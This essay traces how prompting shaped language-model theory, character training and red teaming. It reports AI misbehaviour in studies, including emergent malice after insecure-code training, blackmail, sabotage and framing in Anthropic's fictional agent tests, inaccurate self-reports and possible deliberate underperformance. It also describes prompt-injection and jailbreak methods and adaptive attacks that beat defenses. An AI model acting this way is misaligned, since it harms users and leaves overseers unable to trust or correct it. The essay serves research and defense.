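Suppose the original model, which has the prompt, gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, while the model in training, which doesn't have the prompt, gives each 50%. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training moves the second model's probabilities to 80% and 20%, the loss falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match.

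Context distillation trains a model to respond as if the prompt were in its context. Training on the prompt itself instead teaches the model to predict more text like the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model trained on the list gets very good at counting but doesn't predict that a new text will start at 64.

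The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, though crowd workers slightly preferred the prompted ones. The smaller distilled models had an extra advantage because they learned from the largest model's predictions.

Anthropic then used prompts to generate training data. Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced this method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. They gave a harmful request to a model they had already trained to be helpful. They then prompted the model to criticize its own answer according to a written principle, and prompted it again to rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they trained the model on the original request paired with a revised answer, leaving out the criticism. In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers better followed a principle, and these judgments supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

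The list of principles is called the "constitution". RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* gives "Is the answer truthful?" as an example, and notes that the version published in May 2023 drew on sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. It also says that the constitution was an input to training, not a description of how the finished model behaves.

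Bai and colleagues borrowed explicitly from prompting. They put sample criticisms and revisions in the prompt, and in one version they had the judging model start with "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 users had asked the model to check its own guesses in 2020, but that similarity alone doesn't show that they influenced the later work.

### The predictor and its characters

Prompting also produced a theory of what language models are. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer Janus published an essay, "Simulators". Janus belonged to the circle of GPT-3 prompt programmers and had mostly used the model to run open-ended stories and conversations, some hundreds of pages long. In the essay, Janus credits the word "simulator" to hours spent using GPT-3 this way.

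Janus argued that training doesn't reward a base model for pursuing goals, because it scores each prediction by how well it matches the next token, not by what the prediction leads to. But people in books and forum posts do pursue goals, and a model has to imitate them to predict the text well. Janus concluded that the goals belong to the characters and not to the predictor, which will write a detective and a murderer in the same scene equally readily. Janus called the predictor a simulator and the characters simulacra.

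The essay compares the predictor to the laws of physics. Physics governs everything a student does during an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge rather than a limit of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from one character is weak evidence of what the model could produce with another prompt. This gives a reason for Gwern's rule that failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks knowledge.

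From this theory, Janus also predicted that a base model wouldn't write dull text to make its next prediction easier, or resist being switched off, because nothing in training rewards either behavior. A predictor that wanted to predict well might do either. Gwern had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough come to think of it as an agent who only cares about playing roles. Janus objected that this adds an actor behind the characters, and that nobody had found evidence of one.

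In January 2023, Alexander retold a story from Janus's essay in *Janus' Simulators*. A user got a stupid answer from a language model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a smart one. Janus thought the second prompt had changed the character the model was playing. This is a single anecdote about a base model, and naming an expert in the prompt seldom makes post-trained models more accurate.

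Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but to predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor it. Training could therefore push a predictor toward abilities that none of the people who wrote its training text had. This is compatible with Janus's distinction, but it means watching the characters may be a poor way to learn what the predictor can do.

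In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, separated the model from the character on philosophical grounds. He argued that a bare language model isn't a conversational agent, but becomes part of one when software puts a hidden introduction before the user's question, such as a line describing "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" followed by sample exchanges. He thought it was a mistake to say the bare model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, since it models only which words are likely to follow others. He said the discovery that "think step by step" worked made it very tempting to describe models in human terms.

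In 2023, Shanahan developed the idea of role play in a paper with Reynolds and McDonell, who had written about the "masterful French translator" two years before, so prompt programmers had a direct part in this theory. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. If the player has it generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. A person playing honestly would have picked the object at the start. They argued that the model similarly keeps open a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far.

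Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed a version that researchers could test more directly. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), he argued that a model infers the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author and represents them internally while predicting what comes next. If so, researchers should be able to find traces of those beliefs and goals inside the network.

### What happens to the characters after post-training

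"Simulators" was mainly about base models. Companies then trained those models to behave as assistants. According to Alexander, a model that could once play anyone "only ever simulates one character, the HHH Assistant". Post-training might select a character the model could already play, or it might change the predictor so much that the theory in "Simulators" no longer applies.

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2022) showed when the two come apart. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the best possible result of training is

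p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the original probability of a response, r(x) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward as the evidence. Take two responses that start out equally likely and differ by 1 in reward. If β is 1, training makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other, but if β is 0.1, it makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 in a 2022 paper, which is like counting the same evidence a thousand times. Real training also stops well before the best possible result, so the formula is only a rough guide to what companies do.

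In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character, which they call the Assistant. In their view, each training example raises the probability of the kinds of character who would give the response it contains. They say the idea isn't new, citing Janus, Andreas and Shanahan. They give the fourteen-conversation prompt as an example of how to make a simple assistant without further training.

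Their best case is a surprising 2025 result in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models then said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. If 1% of the characters a model might be playing are malicious, and malicious characters are ten times as likely as the others to slip in a security hole, one example raises the probability of a malicious character from 1% to about 9%. A second raises it to about 50%. But if the user asked for insecure code, a helpful character would write it too, so the example is no evidence of malice.

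Researchers have found that models trained with such requests in the prompt, a method called inoculation prompting, don't become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues fitted their theory to the insecure-code result afterward, but it is hard to see why adding a request would help if the code alone made the models malicious. The Codex experiments had shown something similar on a smaller scale, with buggy examples in a prompt leading to more bugs in new functions.

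Some of their other evidence is weaker. They started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. The paperclips surely came from that writing, but the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal. They also attribute some mistakes that are unlike human ones, such as calling 9.11 larger than 9.9, to the limits of the predictor and not to the character. This is plausible, but the exception makes their theory hard to refute.

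The same researchers report evidence that post-training changes more than the Assistant. They wrote a user message that promises a harmless probability problem if a coin comes up heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it comes up tails, and they cut the message off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's part of the text, which the Assistant doesn't write.

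Marks and colleagues describe several views of what could be going on:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the predictor has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the "operating system" view, the predictor has no goals, and only the characters do.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. It could keep users engaged, for instance, even if no single character had that aim.

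The coin result is hard to reconcile with a strict operating system view, as is another test with a strong shoggoth view. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. It treated the sentence as part of a programming file and completed the file, much as a base model would. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter, and they expect that much more post-training could make their theory less accurate.

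### Looking for characters inside the network

Andreas's idea that models represent an author's traits can be checked by measuring a network's internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns of activity that control traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. To find one, researchers use character prompts as a measuring tool. They tell a model to show the trait, tell it in other prompts to avoid the trait, and have it answer the same questions both times. Subtracting the average activity in the second case from the average in the first gives the vector:

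v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Adding v to the network's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting v weakens it. As Marks and colleagues point out, training data that gives a model the trait also shifts its activity along v. This suggests that prompting for a character and training one partly use the same mechanisms. Prompts shift activity along v too, but that is weaker evidence because v was derived from prompts.

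Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) had open models play 275 roles and found that the models' internal activity varied most with how closely a role resembled the Assistant. The Assistant was at one end of this "assistant axis", near helpful human professionals. Base models had the same axis before any post-training, so the later training had apparently moved the models to one end of an existing range. When the researchers pushed the activity toward the other end, the models seemed to stop identifying as AIs. The Assistant is therefore the default character, but emotional conversations could also move a model away from it, and a long enough conversation can still bring out other characters.

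This is good support for the persona selection model, but Marks and colleagues caution that patterns a network reuses from its base model may be easier for researchers to recognize than patterns it learned in post-training. If so, researchers using current tools will find too much evidence of selection.

### Writing a better character

If post-training selects a character, developers need to decide who it should be. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025), a pseudonymous blogger who had criticized how researchers tested GPT-3 since its release, argued that developers had never properly done so. The HHH prompt was used to make a base model predict a kind of AI assistant that hardly existed in its training text, and the prompt's short list of virtues left most of the character open. On this account, later models filled the gap partly with what people had since written about AI, including predictions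 that it would turn on its makers.

In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist objected to separating character training from safety training, since both shape the character. Anthropic had made character training a separate stage in 2024. nostalgebraist also advised companies not to teach the assistant to call itself a next-token predictor, because that description fits the simulator, not the character. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with almost all of the essay but doubted that writing about future AI risks affects models much.

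Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues that is relevant to Hubinger's doubt. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The effect is therefore real, but the researchers deliberately increased the share of such text, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary articles about AI risk matter.

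Anthropic tried the remedy on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which Claude, working as an agent, could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse on the sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so a name in a prompt could partly undo the effect of character training.

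The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three tests, after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written with extra instructions | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
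| The same advice, without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

The "extra instructions" were a character prompt. The most effective one described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, admits uncertainty and opposes deception. The researchers included it while the model wrote the examples and removed it before training. This resembles context distillation, except that the model learned from finished responses instead of lists of probabilities. The assistant behaved well in the ordinary examples too, but with the character prompt it also explained its values. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching the reasons for good behavior works better than showing the behavior alone.

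The advice results support this. In these conversations, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, so the training looked very different from the tests. Training on the topic alone helped little, as the last row shows. Almost all the benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, though the rewriting may have improved more than the answers' reasoning.

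In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was written with blackmail in mind. This is the result to expect under the persona selection model, since the stories change how the language model predicts AI characters will behave in general. The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, though, and they don't know whether the stories had to show good psychological health, as theirs did, or whether stories about any AI that was kind and ethical would have worked.

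Training on examples that closely resembled the tests reduced misbehavior on those tests but not on a broader set of audits. Kutasov and colleagues warned that such training probably fixes the symptom and leaves the underlying problem in place. Teaching the constitution also had limits, since their models afterward gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. The two answers should have been the same if training had settled on a single character called Claude.

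## How informal prompt attacks became red-teaming practice

The people who learned to get good text out of GPT-3 also learned to make it write things its makers didn't want. Gwern remarked in a parenthetical aside on his GPT-3 page that where there is "prompt programming", there must be "prompt hacking". He gave AI Dungeon players as an example, and suspected that a model able to follow instructions could do things nobody had foreseen. Within three years, companies were recruiting people to attack their models so that they could find and fix faults. This is called red teaming, after the "red" side that plays the enemy in military war games.

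### Prompt injection

The first prompt attack to get a lasting name exploited the way programmers built products on GPT-3. A translation service, for example, could join a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed and send GPT-3 the result as a single piece of text. If the user typed a new instruction, GPT-3 might follow it instead of translating. On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside, known on Twitter for his GPT-3 experiments, posted several examples. In one, the attack worked even though the fixed instruction warned that the text might contain tricks.

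The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the commands and user data separately, and Willison hoped for something similar in language models. But OpenAI already had a model that accepted instructions and text separately, and injected instructions still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison thought that truly separating them was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models were then designed. GPT-3 received one sequence of tokens, and nothing in it reliably marked which words came from the developer.

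Others had found the problem first. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes the company's private report to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. On May 13, a Twitter user asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" was possible, and Willison later credited that user with the term.

Proposed defenses failed within days. Goodside suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks, but another user found a way around it. Some people wanted a second model to check for attacks, but the attacker's text could contain instructions for that model too. On September 15, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he could beat SQL injection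 but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, a second kind of attack, which users called jailbreaking, became a popular pastime. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, and users competed to get around that training. A prompt injection overrides the instructions of whoever built a product, while a jailbreak gets a model to break the rules its maker trained into it. Screenshots of successful jailbreaks spread on Twitter and Reddit, where AI companies could see them.

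### What the attackers thought they knew

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models with prompts. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, artists, security testers, employees of Microsoft and Google, and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

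The interviews averaged almost an hour. After the first one, the researchers began asking participants to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud. They wanted to bring out tacit knowledge, since people can often explain a choice as they make it even if they can't state a general rule. They then marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts with 265 tags and sorted the tags into categories. This method, called grounded theory, builds a theory from what people say, for later studies to test.

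Participants had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others proposed "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues settled on red teaming and defined it by five features: it seeks a model's limits, has no malicious intent, is manual, relies on a team effort and requires an "alchemist mindset", which means mixing ingredients to see what happens without knowing why. One participant rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, whereas he was working with a "pile of powders and potions". He thought the talk of magic kept him honest about how little he understood.

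Two of the five features largely reflect how the researchers chose participants. They looked for people who shared their attacks openly, so they were unlikely to meet criminals, and they deliberately studied manual work. The alchemist mindset is a more informative finding, though not everyone had it. One participant, for example, had a definite theory that a prompt should read like directions for a diligent person with a high school education who isn't allowed to ask questions.

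From the demonstrations and interviews, the researchers compiled 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of the request, such as its style or encoding, or injects instructions | 3 |
| Rhetoric | Persuades or questions the model as if it were a person | 2 |
| Possible worlds | Describes a setting where different rules apply | 2 |
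| Fictionalizing | Turns the request into a story, a genre or a role | 3 |
| Stratagems | Exploits random sampling, or asks the model to help with the attack | 2 |

Many of these attacks came from the same beliefs that GPT-3 users had applied to ordinary tasks. Participants gave models examples to continue, assigned them characters, and adjusted the temperature. One wrote formally and avoided spelling mistakes because, he said, bad questions on the internet tend to get bad answers. He was applying the implied-author theory from 2020 to post-trained models, for which it is much less reliable.

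Gwern's rule that one successful prompt is enough suits an attacker particularly well, because a company has to stop every harmful prompt. When the researchers asked a professional whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, he said yes and couldn't think of a time his team had failed. But a success doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. Another participant described people who regenerated an answer 100 times, got 12 toxic ones and declared the model "12% toxic". That figure applies only to one prompt, which they had probably picked because it worked.

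Participants also recognized that their knowledge went out of date. Companies blocked attacks from week to week during the study, and by the time the paper appeared, many of the demonstrated techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. The researchers concluded that specific techniques stop working sooner than the general strategies behind them. One participant expected that direct commands to override instructions would disappear first, and that attacks exploiting real ambiguity about what is appropriate would last longer.

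Most knowledge about prompt attacks circulated as screenshots on Twitter, Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. One participant estimated that the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people, and said it worked like improv comedy, with everyone varying the same idea. People were careful to credit each other. Few kept orderly records, though many thought they should. One professional team started with academic methods for attacking other kinds of AI, but found them little help with text. It then did what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing and built a new collection of tricks.

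The interviews show what skilled people believed but don't test whether their techniques worked better than a beginner's guesses. In a later experiment with 92 people, which the paper cites, Yu and colleagues found that people without special training could jailbreak models effectively. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often, so skill does seem to help.

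### Crowds and automatic attackers

AI companies had started testing their models this way before ChatGPT. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one to continue from. This gave the worker two chances to find a fault and produced data for training a model to score harmlessness. After each conversation, workers rated their success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks and counted roughly 35% as successful.

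The researchers compared four kinds of model, each in three sizes up to 52 billion parameters:

- a plain model with one sample conversation to make it act as an assistant;
- a model with Anthropic's fourteen-conversation prompt;
- a model that wrote 16 responses and offered only the two that scored as least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to get good scores.

The prompt of fourteen conversations made no discernible difference to how often the crowdworkers' attacks succeeded. It had reduced toxic language in Anthropic's earlier tests, but those used a fixed set of openings, while the crowdworkers could adapt to each answer and keep trying.

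Training worked better. Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, according to the harmlessness scores, though workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The models that picked from 16 responses were the hardest to attack overall, but they often avoided harm by giving evasive answers.

A crowd provides fewer independent points of view than its size suggests. About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attacks. Some filled in the same template repeatedly with different words, which was a sensible way to earn money at $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. None attacked the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. Anthropic's own staff, attacking the models informally, succeeded by asking them to play a malevolent character. This entire class of attack was missing from the crowd's data, although the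 idea was obvious to anyone who had spent time with GPT-3.

People also disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings and the original worker's using Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and Pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. If raters agree 75% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.5. The researchers got 0.32 for the five-point ratings and 0.49 when they reduced these to success or failure. A success rate from such a study therefore depends a good deal on who does the rating.

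Earlier in 2022, a group at DeepMind had tried replacing the crowd with a language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions, a second to answer them, and a third to flag offensive answers. The second was a chatbot made by putting a handwritten prompt in front of Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. Given a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, the first model wrote 500,000. The third model flagged the chatbot's answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, as offensive.

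The researchers then used few-shot prompting to find harder questions. They put five earlier questions in the prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to

exp(r / T)

where r is the estimated probability that the question's answer was offensive and T is 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 is therefore e³, or about 20 times, as likely to become an example as one with r = 0.6. This raised the rate of offensive answers while keeping the questions about as varied as before.

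Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but the questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A version kept closer to the original model produced questions about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human attackers in an older dataset.

People and programs also found different faults. The human questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the program's first batch and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. The program was better at finding innocent questions that produced offensive answers, which ordinary users are more likely to ask. Perez and colleagues recommended using it to complement manual testing. Their results depended on the third model, which could raise false alarms or miss whole kinds of harm. Someone also still had to write a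 prompt for each new kind of test, though this usually took only a few minutes.

### Jobs, contests and company methods

After ChatGPT's release, companies needed people who could find faults faster than the public did. Inie and colleagues write that developers urgently wanted red teamers and professional prompt engineers, and used the attackers' public collections as a resource. Some of the study's participants already had such jobs, including one "staff prompt engineer". Another said he wanted somebody to hire him. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hired Goodside around this time.

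Public contests brought in many more people. In August 2023, about 2,200 people took turns attacking models from eight companies at a White House-supported event at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. They had 50 minutes each and produced more than 17,000 conversations. Such an event can show how a wide range of people approach a model, but many of the attacks that Inie's participants described took longer than 50 minutes and could last an afternoon.

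By then, red teaming had become a standard promise in company statements and government policy. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent cases and the research literature and found no settled meaning for the term. They thought the practice could be valuable but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". The disagreement among Ganguli's raters supports them on one point, which is that a company's claim to have red-teamed a model means very little unless the company explains who attacked it, for how long, and what they counted as a failure.

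The larger companies published accounts of their methods. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry group. Microsoft's testers explored products in weekly sprints, and the company built much larger test sets from the examples they found. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process, in which people look for new problems, software generates variations on what they find, and the company runs the resulting tests on later models.

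OpenAI asks testers to record each finding in a set form, with the prompt and response, the type of harm, its severity, and notes on how they judged the severity. The form addresses the complaint about scattered screenshots and messy notes. The severity notes capture some of the tester's judgment, but the record still leaves out the failed attempts and hunches that led to the finding.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers are most useful when a model can do something new and nobody yet knows what a good test would measure. When OpenAI added speech to GPT-4o, for example, testers found that the model sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice, which an older set of text prompts couldn't have revealed. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found a category of "visual synonyms" that got past its filter for sexual content, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before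 release.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends imitating real attacks on complete products as well as testing the model alone. Prompt injection is a good reason to test the whole product, because the weakness lies in how a product combines instructions with other people's text. The danger is greater when a model can also act on what it reads. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to find security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users.

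### From manual skill to fixed tests

To compare models, researchers usually need to give each one the same prompts, so much of the attackers' craft has ended up in datasets. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse these datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study describes academic practice better than company practice.

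Unlike Inie's alchemists, twenty of these practitioners treated the work as a search through all possible prompts, and they valued high success rates, wide coverage and efficiency. The interviewees of 2022 had regarded rewriting prompts as the skill itself, but one of these practitioners said he didn't much like research on it because it contributed little in the way of technology.

The biggest loss in the move from informal attacks to red teaming may be the extended conversation. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, though some attacks need several turns. A dataset of single prompts doesn't show what an attacker would have tried after a refusal. One of Inie's participants described starting with a harmless question and gradually asking for more. One of the 22 had found that a model could refuse a direct request for dangerous instructions but give them after a conversation that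 concealed the purpose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a test by Singhania and colleagues in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English.

Researchers who reuse a dataset also inherit earlier decisions about what counts as harmful. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing data, sometimes to allow a fair comparison with earlier papers that had used it. One found that a dataset with more than 100 labeled harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings of the same few. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Participants seldom made such corrections or questioned the categories they had inherited.

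Deciding whether an attack succeeded is still difficult. Some participants used a program that looks for harmful words, which makes many mistakes. Others used a language model as judge, which could give different scores to the same prompt. Even a person may be unsure when a model agrees to explain something dangerous but gets the instructions wrong. Most participants trusted human judgment more, but only eight reported using it, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the human judges.

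There are still good reasons to automate testing. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, far too many for people to read. A company can rerun an automatic test on every new version of a model, and use a fixed set of prompts to check whether an old fault has come back. A large test can also be used to estimate an upper limit on how often a model fails. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 500 prompts the limit is 0.6%, and for the 500,000 questions in the DeepMind study it would be 0.0006%.

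This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test, and an attacker will look for other kinds. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Automatic attacks that adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers, in a competition with more than 500 participants, also got past the defenses. The main weakness of the earlier tests was therefore that they didn't adapt to the defense, which a program can do as well as a person.

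Automated attack tools have also adopted some of the techniques of earlier manual attacks. Inie and colleagues cite a 2024 tool by Zeng and colleagues that rewrites requests using a catalog of persuasion techniques from social science. It outperformed purely algorithmic attacks. Inie and colleagues still think that reducing the work to an automated process loses part of the skill, which their participants described as intuition. The results so far suggest that once someone has identified a promising kind of attack, programs can do much of the work of varying and repeating it.

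Human testers in 2026 contribute most where nobody has yet defined what counts as a failure. They can notice an unexpected behavior in a new product, follow it through a conversation and decide whether it matters. That decision may require expertise that prompt writers and judge models lack. One of the 22 practitioners pointed out that only a professional can tell whether instructions for making poison gas would work, yet none of them had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. OpenAI did bring in scientists to assess its o1 models' biological experiment protocols and laboratory safety advice.

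## Whether prompting knowledge counts as science

Some red teamers called their work alchemy, and many researchers use the same comparison to dismiss prompting. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that prompting is a behavioral science. They compare a language model to a newly discovered organism, because people train models rather than program them and don't know in advance what a model can do. On this view, giving a model different texts and recording its responses is an ordinary way to study it.

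One proposed distinction is between prompt engineering and prompt science. Prompt engineering is the search for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset, without trying to explain why it works. Prompt science uses prompts to find and confirm regularities in a model's output, and must make claims that could turn out to be false. By this standard, Sabeti was doing prompt science on a small scale when he ranked his story openings in advance, while the Google DeepMind program that found "Take a deep breath" was doing prompt engineering.

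In 2023, Microsoft researchers explored an early version of GPT-4 and reported new abilities, such as writing a small 3D game from scratch. McCoy and colleagues then varied tasks systematically to see how far such abilities went. One task used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with another a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 did far better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with others. A model that had fully learned the general rule should do equally well with any shift, so the researchers learned something about where the ability came from without looking inside the model.

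### Whether successful methods get new names

Holtzman and Tan say prompting has a poor reputation partly because once a prompting method succeeds, researchers rename it and stop thinking of it as prompting. Their examples include in-context learning, the term for what a model does with the examples in a few-shot prompt.

The record doesn't support this example. Brown and colleagues used the term in the same 2020 paper that made few-shot prompts famous, so the name came with the discovery. People also still call the method prompting. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, calls it "few-shot or multishot prompting", and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* has a section on it.

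Another of their examples, DSPy, is more convincing. It is software that builds and optimizes prompts, and its makers advertise it as "programming—not prompting". Constitutional AI falls in between. It relied on prompts but also changed the model's weights, so it is fair to call it a training method.

### Three objections

Many findings about prompts hold only for particular models. Holtzman and Tan's example of a falsifiable claim is that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on math benchmarks. This was true of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in 2022, but a 2024 replication on newer models found no average gain. The claim is testable, as they say, but incomplete unless it names the model.

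Those who count prompting knowledge as science argue that few-shot prompts, step-by-step prompting and supplying retrieved documents have all worked across families of large models, and that testing a finding on several models is a good way to see whether it generalizes. This is fair for those methods, but they are the ones that survived. The best order for a set of examples, by contrast, hardly carried over from one size of GPT-3 to another.

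Critics also compare prompting to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model produces answers only in combination with a prompt and a sampling method, so a better prompt reveals a real capability of the combination. They think the real problem is that researchers optimize prompts too little. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to measure a model without a prompt, but it doesn't address the false gains from picking the highest of many scores.

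The third objection is that explanations often come after the results. Holtzman and Tan suggest that models are sensitive to small changes in wording because they infer the context and the author from very little text. They imagine a comma that looks meaningless to people but appeared with correct math in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but it fits almost any outcome. If typos lower a score, one can say the model inferred a careless writer, and if they don't, that it had enough other evidence. A proper test would first measure how often each wording appears with correct answers in the training data, and then use that to predict which prompts will do better.

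### Prompts and the inside of the network

Holtzman and Tan think researchers give too much credit to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from the numbers inside it. To compare the two, they borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr:

- what a system does, and why;
- what procedure it follows;
- how its physical parts carry out that procedure.

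Holtzman and Tan think prompting is best at the first level and interpretability at the third, and that both can help with the second. Interpretability researchers have, for example, fully worked out how a small network does modular addition, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 2 o'clock. The network turns the numbers into rotations around a circle. But this kind of analysis is very hard to do on a model with billions of parameters, whereas anyone can prompt one. Holtzman and Tan also say that interpretability has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected, and that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding unknown concepts in a network, are unreliable.

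Interpretability researchers reasonably answer that behavior can mislead. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the team asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not the procedure it had used.

Deliberate underperformance is a harder problem for prompt science. Holtzman and Tan write that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", meaning that being studied doesn't change how they behave. Safety researchers don't assume this, because a model that can recognize a test might do badly on purpose. Prompts alone may not be enough to tell such a model from one that lacks the ability. Prompting can also be combined with the study of a model's internals, as when researchers used contrasting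 character prompts to find persona vectors. Holtzman and Tan agree that the two methods are complementary.

### Making the results repeatable

Chirag Shah's *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop* (2025) is harsher about current practice, and calls the use of ad hoc prompt engineering in research "dangerous". A researcher who keeps changing a prompt until the output looks right may also be changing their idea of what "right" means. Shah proposes a procedure for studies in which a model labels or generates data:

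1. Set up the task with any reasonable prompt.
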